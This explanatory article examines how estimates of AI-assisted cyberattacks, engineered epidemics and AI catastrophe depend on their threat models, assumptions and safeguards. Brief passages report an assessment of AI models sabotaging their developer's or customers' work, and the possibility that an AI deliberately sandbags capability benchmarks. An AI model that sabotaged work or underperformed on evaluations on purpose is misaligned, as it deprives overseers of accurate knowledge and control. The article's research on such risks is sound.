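# How AI risk estimates depend on the threat model behind them

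## What an AI risk estimate takes for granted

An AI risk estimate is the probability or expected amount of harm that someone assigns to a bad outcome involving artificial intelligence. The outcome might be an epidemic that a terrorist starts with a chatbot's help, or an AI system that acts against the people running it. AI companies, forecasting groups and academics publish such estimates, and governments increasingly ask for them. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these documents largely don't specify a method, and that the field has not agreed on one.

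Every AI risk estimate holds only under assumptions about who causes the harm, what the AI can do and which protections are working. Two estimates may seem to contradict each other only because their assumptions differ.

### Risk as three questions

A widely used definition of risk comes from nuclear engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The analyst lists scenarios and gives each scenario sᵢ a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ. The risk is the whole set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ).

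Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk with a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that large. They disliked the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to one certain death, and few people would regard those as the same risk. Most published AI risk numbers are a single point on such a curve, because each is the estimated chance of exceeding one chosen size of harm.

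The next decade will happen only once, so the probability in an AI risk estimate can't be an observed frequency. Kaplan and Garrick treated probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge. They defined its scale using a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. They also quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a probability depends on all the other propositions the reasoner takes into account. Their example was a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach inside, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

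Jaynes argued that two ideal reasoners with the same background information must assign the same probability. Experts are not ideal reasoners, and some of their disagreement is ordinary error. Still, when two AI risk estimates are far apart, a useful first check is whether the people who made them started from the same assumptions.

### Threat models

In AI risk, the first of the three questions usually takes the form of a threat model, a stated account of who or what causes a harm, with which capabilities, by which route and against which safeguards. The term comes from computer security, where the defender wants to protect the computer system. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides of an application, host or other system.

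For AI developers, the system is also a possible source of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, describes threat modelling in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as working out how various actors might use frontier AI to cause harm. Analysts either start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how AI could help cause it, or start from something a model can do and ask what harm it could lead to. The finished scenario specifies the tasks an attacker must carry out, the AI capabilities they would exploit and the other tools they would need.

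People who worry about AI systems escaping human control use the term "threat model" more loosely. LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of that risk takes place, defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It credits the researcher Rohin Shah with a more demanding version, in which the story must cover both how developers arrive at human-level general AI and how that AI leads to catastrophe.

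Threat models also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends updating them regularly as attackers find new methods and as AI shifts the balance between attack and defence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so many have little to update.

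### The conditions behind real numbers

A single forecast can depend on several conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated how large language models might change the risk of an epidemic. The estimates covered only human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and only the year 2028.

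The median expert put that risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Safeguards mattered about as much as capability. If AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

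Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation found that OpenAI's o3 model already met this capability condition by April 2025. The 0.3% baseline therefore came mostly from people who underestimated what AI would be able to do within months of their forecast.

Other estimates cover only certain kinds of attacker. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered only lone wolves. He concluded that the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also enabled them to plan an attack. That figure excludes governments and organised groups, so it isn't closely comparable to the 0.3% above, even though both concern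 epidemics.

In some threat models, the threat is the AI's own behaviour rather than a human attacker. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, assessed the risk of its models sabotaging its own work or that of its customers. It rated this risk "very low but not negligible", according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The rating applied specifically to the use of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, inside and outside the company. Anthropic found that two other models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, did not meet the conditions for coverage.

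A risk estimate also depends on the soundness of the reasoning behind it, a condition rarely stated next to the number. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Even so, the risk may well be very low.

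### From a conditional estimate to a total

Probability theory has a compact notation for these dependencies. Let H stand for the harm and A for the assumptions. P(H | A), read as "the probability of H given A", is the probability of the harm if the assumptions are true. To find it, one looks only at the cases in which A holds and asks in what share of them H also occurs. This is a conditional estimate. P(H) on its own is an all-things-considered estimate, which also allows for the assumptions being false. The law of total probability connects the two:

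P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

The total probability of the harm is an average of its probability when the assumptions hold and its probability when they fail, each weighted by how likely that case is. The outside-model probability is the part of the total that comes from cases in which the model's assumptions fail or its list of scenarios is incomplete. Anyone who reads a conditional estimate as the whole risk has in effect set P(A), the probability that the assumptions hold, to 1.

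An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. It follows the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which calculates risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success, but the example leaves out damage. Suppose that 100 actors want to carry out an attack with an AI model's help. Each makes 0.1 attempts a year, or one every ten years, and each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. At values this small, the expected number is nearly equal to the probability of at least one success. If none of these actors could succeed without the AI, the whole 0.01 is uplift, the field's word for the increase AI causes in an attacker's chance of success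 or in the number of attempts.

The developer now adds a safeguard that stops 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, which lowers the estimate to 0.001 a year. This is a conditional estimate because it assumes the safeguard is running. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it isn't, perhaps because an engineer has misconfigured it. The rate without the safeguard is 0.01, so the all-things-considered estimate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145. This is 45% higher than the conditional estimate, and about a third of the total comes from the case where the safeguard isn't running.

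A stronger safeguard widens the gap, as these equally invented figures show:

| Share of successful attacks that the safeguard stops | Successes a year if it is running | Successes a year allowing a 5% chance that it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.00145 | 1.45 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.000595 | 5.95 |
| 99.9% | 0.00001 | 0.00051 | about 51 |

The total cannot fall below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, however good the safeguard becomes. A developer who reports only the second column would seem to have cut the risk a hundredfold between the first row and the last, but the total falls by less than a factor of three. The lower a conditional estimate is, the more the total depends on how likely its assumptions are to fail.

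### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Nuclear regulators have names for the different ways a calculation like this can go wrong. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method of breaking an accident into steps and assigning a probability to each. It sorts an analyst's lack of knowledge into three types.

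Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values in a model. In the invented example, the chance of success might be 0.0003 or 0.003 instead of 0.001. Analysts usually replace the single value with a range, give each value in it a probability, and carry that range through the calculation. Murray and colleagues do this by asking experts for a most likely value and an interval around it, then making thousands of random draws.

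Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right structure. The example assumes that attackers attack at the same rate whether or not the safeguard is running. If they can tell when it is down and wait until then, far more than 5% of attempts will face no safeguard, and better estimates of the existing inputs will not correct the calculation. The usual response is to try a different structure and see how much the result changes. Drouin and colleagues concede that the line between parameter and model uncertainty is not sharp, since changing a parameter's value can amount to slightly changing the model's form.

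Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the risk model includes every scenario that matters. The 100 actors are all outsiders who use the developer's service, so the sum leaves out an employee who copies the AI model and runs it elsewhere. Drouin and colleagues divide such gaps into known and unknown ones. An analyst may knowingly leave out earthquakes, for example, for lack of time or a method, and can then calculate a pessimistic upper limit for the risk they add. This can't be done for a scenario nobody has thought of, so Drouin and colleagues turn to measures outside the calculation, such as safety margins, which are extra protection or stricter limits in case the calculated risk is too low.

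### Changing a condition and leaving the list

Any AI risk number therefore raises two separate questions. The first is how much the number changes when a stated condition changes. Analysts can answer it by recalculating, or by asking their experts again under the new condition. Removing the safeguard multiplies the invented figure by ten, and granting AI the skill of top virologists multiplies the experts' median by five. The second question is how much probability lies outside every stated condition. Recalculating does not help there, because the calculation contains only what someone thought to include. The 5% outage was initially left out. It became a stated condition once somebody named it and gave it a probability, but the calculation still omitted whatever nobody had named.

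The second question is harder to answer for AI than for the reactors on which engineers developed these methods. Classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. Historical data offer little help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that AI risk numbers, where they exist at all, often come from consulting experts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that a whole safety assessment may become invalid when its assumptions about the system's behaviour or safeguards fail, and that assessors often do not write those assumptions down.

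Researchers also disagree about whether the missing part can have a probability at all. Kaplan and Garrick thought that an analyst could use evidence in the ordinary way to estimate one, even for a category of "other" scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that in frontier AI, probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" where nobody can list the relevant events.

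## Misuse estimates under different attackers, capabilities and safeguards

In misuse, a person causes harm with the help of an AI system. Several published estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks and epidemics state their conditions clearly enough for a reader to see how changing one affects the estimate. A single change usually raises or lowers the estimate by a factor of two to seven. Almost all of these factors are opinions, because nobody has measured how much real-world harm a given AI capability causes.

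### A cyberattack estimate, step by step

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on AI-assisted cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, using the method that Murray and colleagues set out in a companion paper. For each kind they calculated the expected damage in a year:

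annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The team first chose nine scenarios from the 560 combinations of attacker type, target type and attack method that the lists in the companion paper allow. It favoured attacks with a long record, dropped unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists against critical infrastructure, and included only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. Because of that last rule, the nine results cannot show how AI affects cybercrime as a whole.

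The attackers span a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. They range from amateurs who trick firms into paying altered invoices to a leading state's cyber unit that steals weapons designs. Attackers in between steal data, sell stolen passwords, knock websites offline, use ransomware against firms or attack electricity networks. The last two types of attack each have separate scenarios for small and large targets.

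The next step was to estimate a baseline, the damage to expect if attackers got no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues published their full working for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which groups of about ten criminals steal a firm's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. They started with about 700 individuals and groups who carry out ransomware attacks. They assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups targeted firms of this kind. Of the 80 left, they assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, which leaves about ten groups.

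The number of attempts was harder to pin down. The labour available to a ten-person group suggested 150 attempts a year, records of successful attacks suggested 350, and the income a group needs to stay motivated suggested 400. The team settled on 200. For the chance of success, it split an attack into 11 steps, from finding a target to encrypting its files. It treated the first two as certain and gave the other nine chances of between 50% and 90%. An attacker has to get through all of them, and the product is only 6.4%. Damage per success came to about $0.8 million. Most of that was the cost of recovery, and the rest was an average ransom that allowed for the 70% of victims who don't pay. Multiplying the four factors gives the baseline:

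10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This figure depends largely on how narrowly the team defined the scenario. If the groups could get in by any route, 32 would qualify instead of ten. With everything else unchanged, the annual damage would be about $328 million, or 3.2 times as much. The filters were also guesses, and the team's range for the number of groups is one to 40.

To include AI in the calculation, the team measured what it can do using two public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real flaws from programmes in which companies reward people for reporting them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts what each factor would be if a particular task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest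 plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert had to supply 50 such estimates.

Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached gave estimates, and only for ransomware against small firms. They estimated separately, discussed their reasons and then revised their estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security specialists, and one human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

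The last step was to combine these ranges using repeated random draws, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The 100,000 runs produced a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure. Using one expert per run preserves any link between that person's answers, so someone who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals.

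### Results across attackers and capability levels

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best AI of October 2025, when the top published scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest task they had selected.

Estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with late-2025 AI, and generally rose again at the higher capability level. The largest increase from late-2025 AI was in the amateurs' invoice fraud, where the simulated experts pointed out that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. For the attack on a large electricity network, the simulated experts thought that late-2025 AI would not meaningfully help with sophisticated break-ins, but that an AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably would.

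Across the nine models, AI did not consistently help either less skilled or more skilled attackers more. None of the four factors consistently drove the increase, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The paired scenarios differ on whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. In the ransomware pair, the number of groups attacking small firms grew while the number attacking large firms barely changed, but in the electricity pair, the number attacking large networks grew faster.

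In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, late-2025 AI *lowered* the estimate. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead and hinder attackers. This is hard to believe of an elite spy agency, which could stop using a tool that didn't help. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. Many baseline ranges had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

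Small-firm ransomware has the most complete published figures of any scenario. Based on the simulated experts' answers, the most likely annual damage is about $103 million with late-2025 AI and $196 million with the more capable AI, or 1.9 times as much. Both figures are peaks of simulated distributions, whereas the $102 million baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, so the small gap between $102 million and $103 million doesn't show that late-2025 AI made almost no difference.

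The increase comes from modest gains at many steps. The simulated experts' most likely estimate of an attacker's chance of getting into a firm's network rose from 60% at baseline to 77% with the more capable AI. Their estimate for running malicious software there rose from 50% to 60%, and for gaining an administrator's powers from 70% to 82%. Together, these three gains multiply the chance of success by about 1.8. A safeguard that blocked AI help at only one of the steps would leave most of the combined increase in place.

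The doubling is small compared with the uncertainty at either level. With late-2025 AI, 90% of the simulated results fall between $9 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range. Most of this is uncertainty about the model's parameters, since its structure stays the same throughout.

Who made the estimates mattered more than the level of AI. For the same ransomware scenario, human experts expected much larger increases in damage than simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, estimates that are 70% lower on two of them make the total 91% lower, or about one-eleventh as large. If the human experts are nearer the truth, the estimates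 for the other eight scenarios are probably too low as well, since they come entirely from simulated experts. But a few very high estimates raised the human average, so the gap between typical answers is smaller.

The human experts disagreed among themselves about what holds criminals back. Some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to entering the ransomware business. Newcomers need a reputation, and one large operation, LockBit, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI doesn't help with either. Others expected newcomers to work alone using old, freely available ransomware code, especially in countries where the law is weak. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. AI could speed up the slowest technical work, but a group that attacks far more often also attracts more police attention. Better benchmarks would not resolve these disagreements, because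 the disputes are about how criminals behave.

### What the cyber models hold fixed

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, and they list the simplifications behind those figures. One is that the factors are independent, so a better chance of success doesn't attract more attackers in the model, although the team expects that it would in reality. If AI doubles the chance of success, the model doubles the damage, but the damage would quadruple if the number of attackers also doubled.

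The team also assumes that defenders do nothing new, because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This assumption becomes less realistic for estimates further into the future. If defenders responded by halving the attackers' doubled chance of success, the damage would return to its original level.

Cybercrime also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues cite surveys by the security company Sophos, in which the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025 and the average cost of recovery fell by nearly half. A second fall of that size would cancel out the doubling that the simulated experts expected from much more capable AI.

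These risk models do not account for safeguards. The team assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they get around the developer's protections or because they use a modified open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It defends this by noting that people can still jailbreak even the leading models. It suggests multiplying the estimates, as safeguards improve, by the chance that an attacker obtains full access. That chance should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since criminals stopped by the safeguards can still attack without AI. For example, if full access would raise annual damage from $100 million to $300 million, but only a tenth of attackers got it, the damage would be $100 million + 0.1 × $200 million = $120 million.

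The team also gives no figure for total risk. Experts could give credible estimates only for narrowly defined scenarios, and the nine scenarios cover an unknown share of all cybercrime. Within each scenario, the standard technique includes a "leak" term, a small probability that the attack succeeds by some route the model leaves out. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term matters but set it to zero for simplicity. Their estimates are therefore strictly conditional on the modelled routes, with no allowance for others.

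The companion paper also identifies the assumption that could matter most, which is that benchmark scores reflect what the AI can do. Every factor that depends on AI takes a benchmark score as its input, and that score may be too low, either because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the AI's abilities (under-elicitation) or because the AI deliberately performed badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that if they added the probability of under-elicitation to their models, its influence "would dominate any other parameter". They haven't run this calculation, but the reasoning is sound. Errors in separate factors partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low, but a benchmark score that is too low reduces every estimate that depends on it, in all nine scenarios.

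Expected damage is also a poor guide to the worst cases. Murray and colleagues asked experts about averages, and they warn that people find it hard to allow for rare catastrophes when estimating an average. Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked about a catastrophe directly. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about data-damaging worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-quality break-in tools. In that scenario, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

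That is far more than the figure for small-firm ransomware, but the results do not conflict. The ransomware model covers about ten criminal groups attacking one firm at a time, whereas a worm spreads without further effort from its author. The worm survey was also only a pilot, and it assumed the dangerous capability. Halstead and Righetti concluded only that AI companies have good reason to test for it.

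Any dollar figure for AI's effect on cybercrime also depends on how much damage cybercrime already does. According to *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), plausible estimates had spanned several orders of magnitude. The report narrows that range but still extrapolates from Western data to much of the world. If AI multiplies existing damage, an error in the baseline changes the dollar figure but not the ratio, so ratios are the safer result to take from these studies.

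### Epidemics: capability, timing and safeguards

Deliberate epidemics, unlike cybercrime, happen too rarely to provide a baseline. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that finding out whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. It found that the research available at the time was often speculative or weak in its methods. Later work has supplied better-defined threat models and at least one proper test.

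The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 68 experts and forecasters uses some of the better-defined threat models. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match top virologists. That increase corresponds to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

The ratio of five depends on when people thought the capability would arrive. The law of total probability shows how. Let q be the probability that AI has the capability in 2028, and let r be the risk if it does not. A forecaster who holds both of the median views must satisfy this equation:

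0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r cannot be negative, q is at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. If r were 0.2%, q would be only about 8%. A group's medians need not satisfy the equation, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. But an individual's estimates should satisfy it, so a low overall estimate made sense only for somebody who thought the capability was unlikely to arrive by 2028. Most participants did think so, but o3 had met the condition by April 2025, which makes q 100%.

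The capability's early arrival is a strong reason to raise the estimate above 0.3%, but not necessarily to 1.5%. The survey isn't enough to determine the right figure. Someone who expects a capability only after 2030 may give a high conditional estimate because they imagine it alongside everything else AI will be able to do by then. When the capability arrives years early, some of those other advances are missing. A score on a troubleshooting test is also only indirect evidence that AI can help someone in a laboratory.

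The survey's other condition, that half of all non-experts could synthesise influenza virus, was closer to the harm itself. Under that condition, jailbreak protection and compulsory screening of genetic orders lowered the median risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. The median expert thus expected the two safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

That result assumes both safeguards are in force. If there were a one-in-five chance that neither was, the estimate would be 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 1.25% = 0.57%. One in five may well be too low, because laws differ between countries and an AI company can't protect an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Screening has the advantage of not depending on which AI system the attacker used.

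### From a skills test to the risk of an attack

Policymakers want to know how likely an attack is, but capability tests and laboratory studies measure what people can do. Luca Righetti's GovAI report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to estimate that likelihood from such evidence. He estimated that the annual risk from lone attackers rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, a ratio of 6.7, which is the largest in these studies where both figures are available.

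He changed two conditions at once, letting AI help science graduates both make a pathogen and plan an attack, so laboratory skill alone can't account for the ratio. A graduate who can make a virus but can't plan an attack is much less dangerous than one who can do both. An AI developer that tested only for laboratory help would miss the planning half of the threat model.

The laboratory condition is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of graduates who could make the pathogen, which can be a large or small relative increase depending on the starting share. Among 1,000 people who would carry out an attack if they could, if AI raises the share who are able to from 1% to 11%, the number of capable attackers goes from 10 to 110, or 11 times as many. If AI raises the share from 50% to 60%, the number goes from 500 to 600, or 1.2 times as many. Both cases add 100 capable attackers, and so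 roughly the same amount of risk. A risk analyst therefore needs trials to report both the difference and the ratio.

Righetti's figures and the survey of 68 people both indicate that AI could multiply the risk several times over. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two are not fully independent. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped run a forecasting survey for Righetti's report.

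### What a trial of novices can show

A randomised controlled trial can replace some of this opinion with measurement. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how they do. Active Site ran such a trial in 2025 to test whether large language models help novices with practical laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closer to the actual outcome than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

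After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, presumably because the novices had gained less from AI than participants had feared. o3's early success on the virology test had pointed toward higher risk. The simplest explanation for both results is that an AI system can answer hard questions about experiments before it can make a beginner good at doing them. Participants' estimates also moved much closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts.

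The participants then estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found that AI made novices five times as successful. Suppose that a share f of the risk comes from novices and rises in proportion to their success, while the rest stays the same. The total risk is then multiplied by 1 + 4f, which equals 2 if f is a quarter. The participants' estimate would then imply that three-quarters of the risk has little to do with how well novices perform in a laboratory. They may instead have thought that novices face other obstacles that laboratory skill doesn't remove.

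A trial of novices measures one factor from the cyber formula, the chance of success, for one kind of attacker. It doesn't measure whether AI leads more people to try, or how much damage a success would do. Its results also apply directly only to the AI systems the participants used. A trial that finds little benefit from mid-2025 models is good evidence against the claim that those models could turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about models released a year later.

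The result is even weaker evidence about attackers with scientific training. They may gain less from AI than novices do because they already know much of what it could teach them, or more because they can recognise a wrong answer and act on a brief suggestion. The human experts in the ransomware study disagreed in a similar way about criminals. Some thought AI would mainly help weaker groups, since established ones already have the skills, while others replied that a sufficiently capable AI would help everybody. The nine cyber models showed no consistent link between skill and uplift, so a small benefit for novices is a poor guide to the benefit for trained people. Measuring that benefit would take a trial with trained participants, which may be impossible for the most skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers on espionage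 targets.

### The ratios side by side

The table shows the effects of changing one condition or one package of conditions. "Opinion" means that people supplied the estimates, and "simulated opinion" means that an AI model supplied them while playing the role of experts. Only the last two rows are based on measurements, and neither measures harm caused by AI. One compares the shares of Cybench tasks that two AI models solved, and the other uses survey data on ransom payments.

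| Condition changed | Estimate before | Estimate after | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-firm ransomware: from late-2025 AI to AI that solves the hardest selected tasks | $103 million a year | $196 million a year | 1.9 | Simulated opinion; Murray and colleagues |
| Small-firm ransomware without AI: groups get in by any route | $102 million a year | $328 million a year | 3.2 | Calculation from the inputs of Murray and colleagues |
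| Worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026: AI makes elite break-in tools widely available | Not given | Not given | About 3 | Opinion; Halstead and Righetti |
| Expected annual damage from worms: same change | Not given | Tens of billions of dollars | 2 to 5 | Opinion; Halstead and Righetti |
| Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths: AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year | 5 | Opinion; Forecasting Research Institute |
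| Same epidemic: half of non-experts can synthesise influenza virus | 0.3% a year | 1.25% a year | 4.2 | Opinion; Forecasting Research Institute |
| Same epidemic and capability: two safeguards added | 1.25% a year | 0.4% a year | 0.32 | Opinion; Forecasting Research Institute |
| Epidemic caused by a lone attacker: 10 points more science graduates able to make a pathogen, plus help with planning | 0.15% a year | 1.0% a year | 6.7 | Model that relies on judgement; Righetti |
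| Human-caused outbreak: a future trial finds that AI makes novices five times as successful | Not given | Not given | 2 | Opinion; Forecasting Research Institute |
| Cybench tasks solved: from GPT-4o (May 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 12.5% | About 48% | 3.8 | Measurement of capability; Murray and colleagues |
| Average ransom payment, firms of all sizes: from 2024 to 2025 | $2 million | $1 million | 0.5 | Survey by Sophos, cited by Murray and colleagues |

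## Estimates of AI catastrophe under different questions and model structures

Changing one condition usually changes a misuse estimate by a factor of two to seven. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control away from humanity differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from less than 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

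People who agree on many facts about AI can still give very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They may be estimating different events, combining the steps towards a catastrophe differently, or giving the same steps different probabilities. Where a comparison is possible, the probabilities of the steps account for most of the gap. The largest disagreement is over whether people would stop a dangerous AI system in time.

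### Different events under one name

The same list gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the interview in which he gave that range as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He combined the risk from AI models themselves with the risk from people, organisations and countries. A world war fought with AI-designed weapons would presumably count, even if every AI system had obeyed its users. Someone with the same expectations who estimated only the chance of extinction by a disobedient AI would give a lower number.

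In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the chance that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% for extinction and 2.13%, or 5.6 times as high, for the smaller catastrophe. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%, a fourfold difference. The choice of group mattered slightly more than the choice of event, as the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for the smaller catastrophe.

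These medians are now mainly of historical interest because the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Individual answers also varied enormously. Even without seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers on extinction ranged from about 0.0001% to 37%.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, tests the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. Its *FAQ* gives the exact wording. In the general version, respondents estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A "control" version covers the same outcome but counts only cases caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. A third version adds a 100-year limit to the general one.

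In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the general version, which asked about extinction caused by AI advances, 10% for the control version, which asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI, and 5% for the version with the time limit. The control version's median was twice the general version's, even though losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be the more probable event. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The time limit also had little effect on the mean, which was 16.2% without it and 14.4% with it. The choice between median and mean affects the estimate more than either change in wording, since the same answers to the general version have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

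All three versions of the question combine extinction with disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to each. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction. Newspapers therefore overstate what the survey found when they report that AI researchers see a "5% chance of extinction".

The answer format can affect estimates even more than the question does. The tournament's organisers found that one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that nobody appears to have replicated this result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the 5% median, but it helps less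 with the lowest answers, because someone who wrote 1% may have meant something far smaller.

### Who answers

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. A higher response rate among worried researchers, which many people suspect, can't explain that result.

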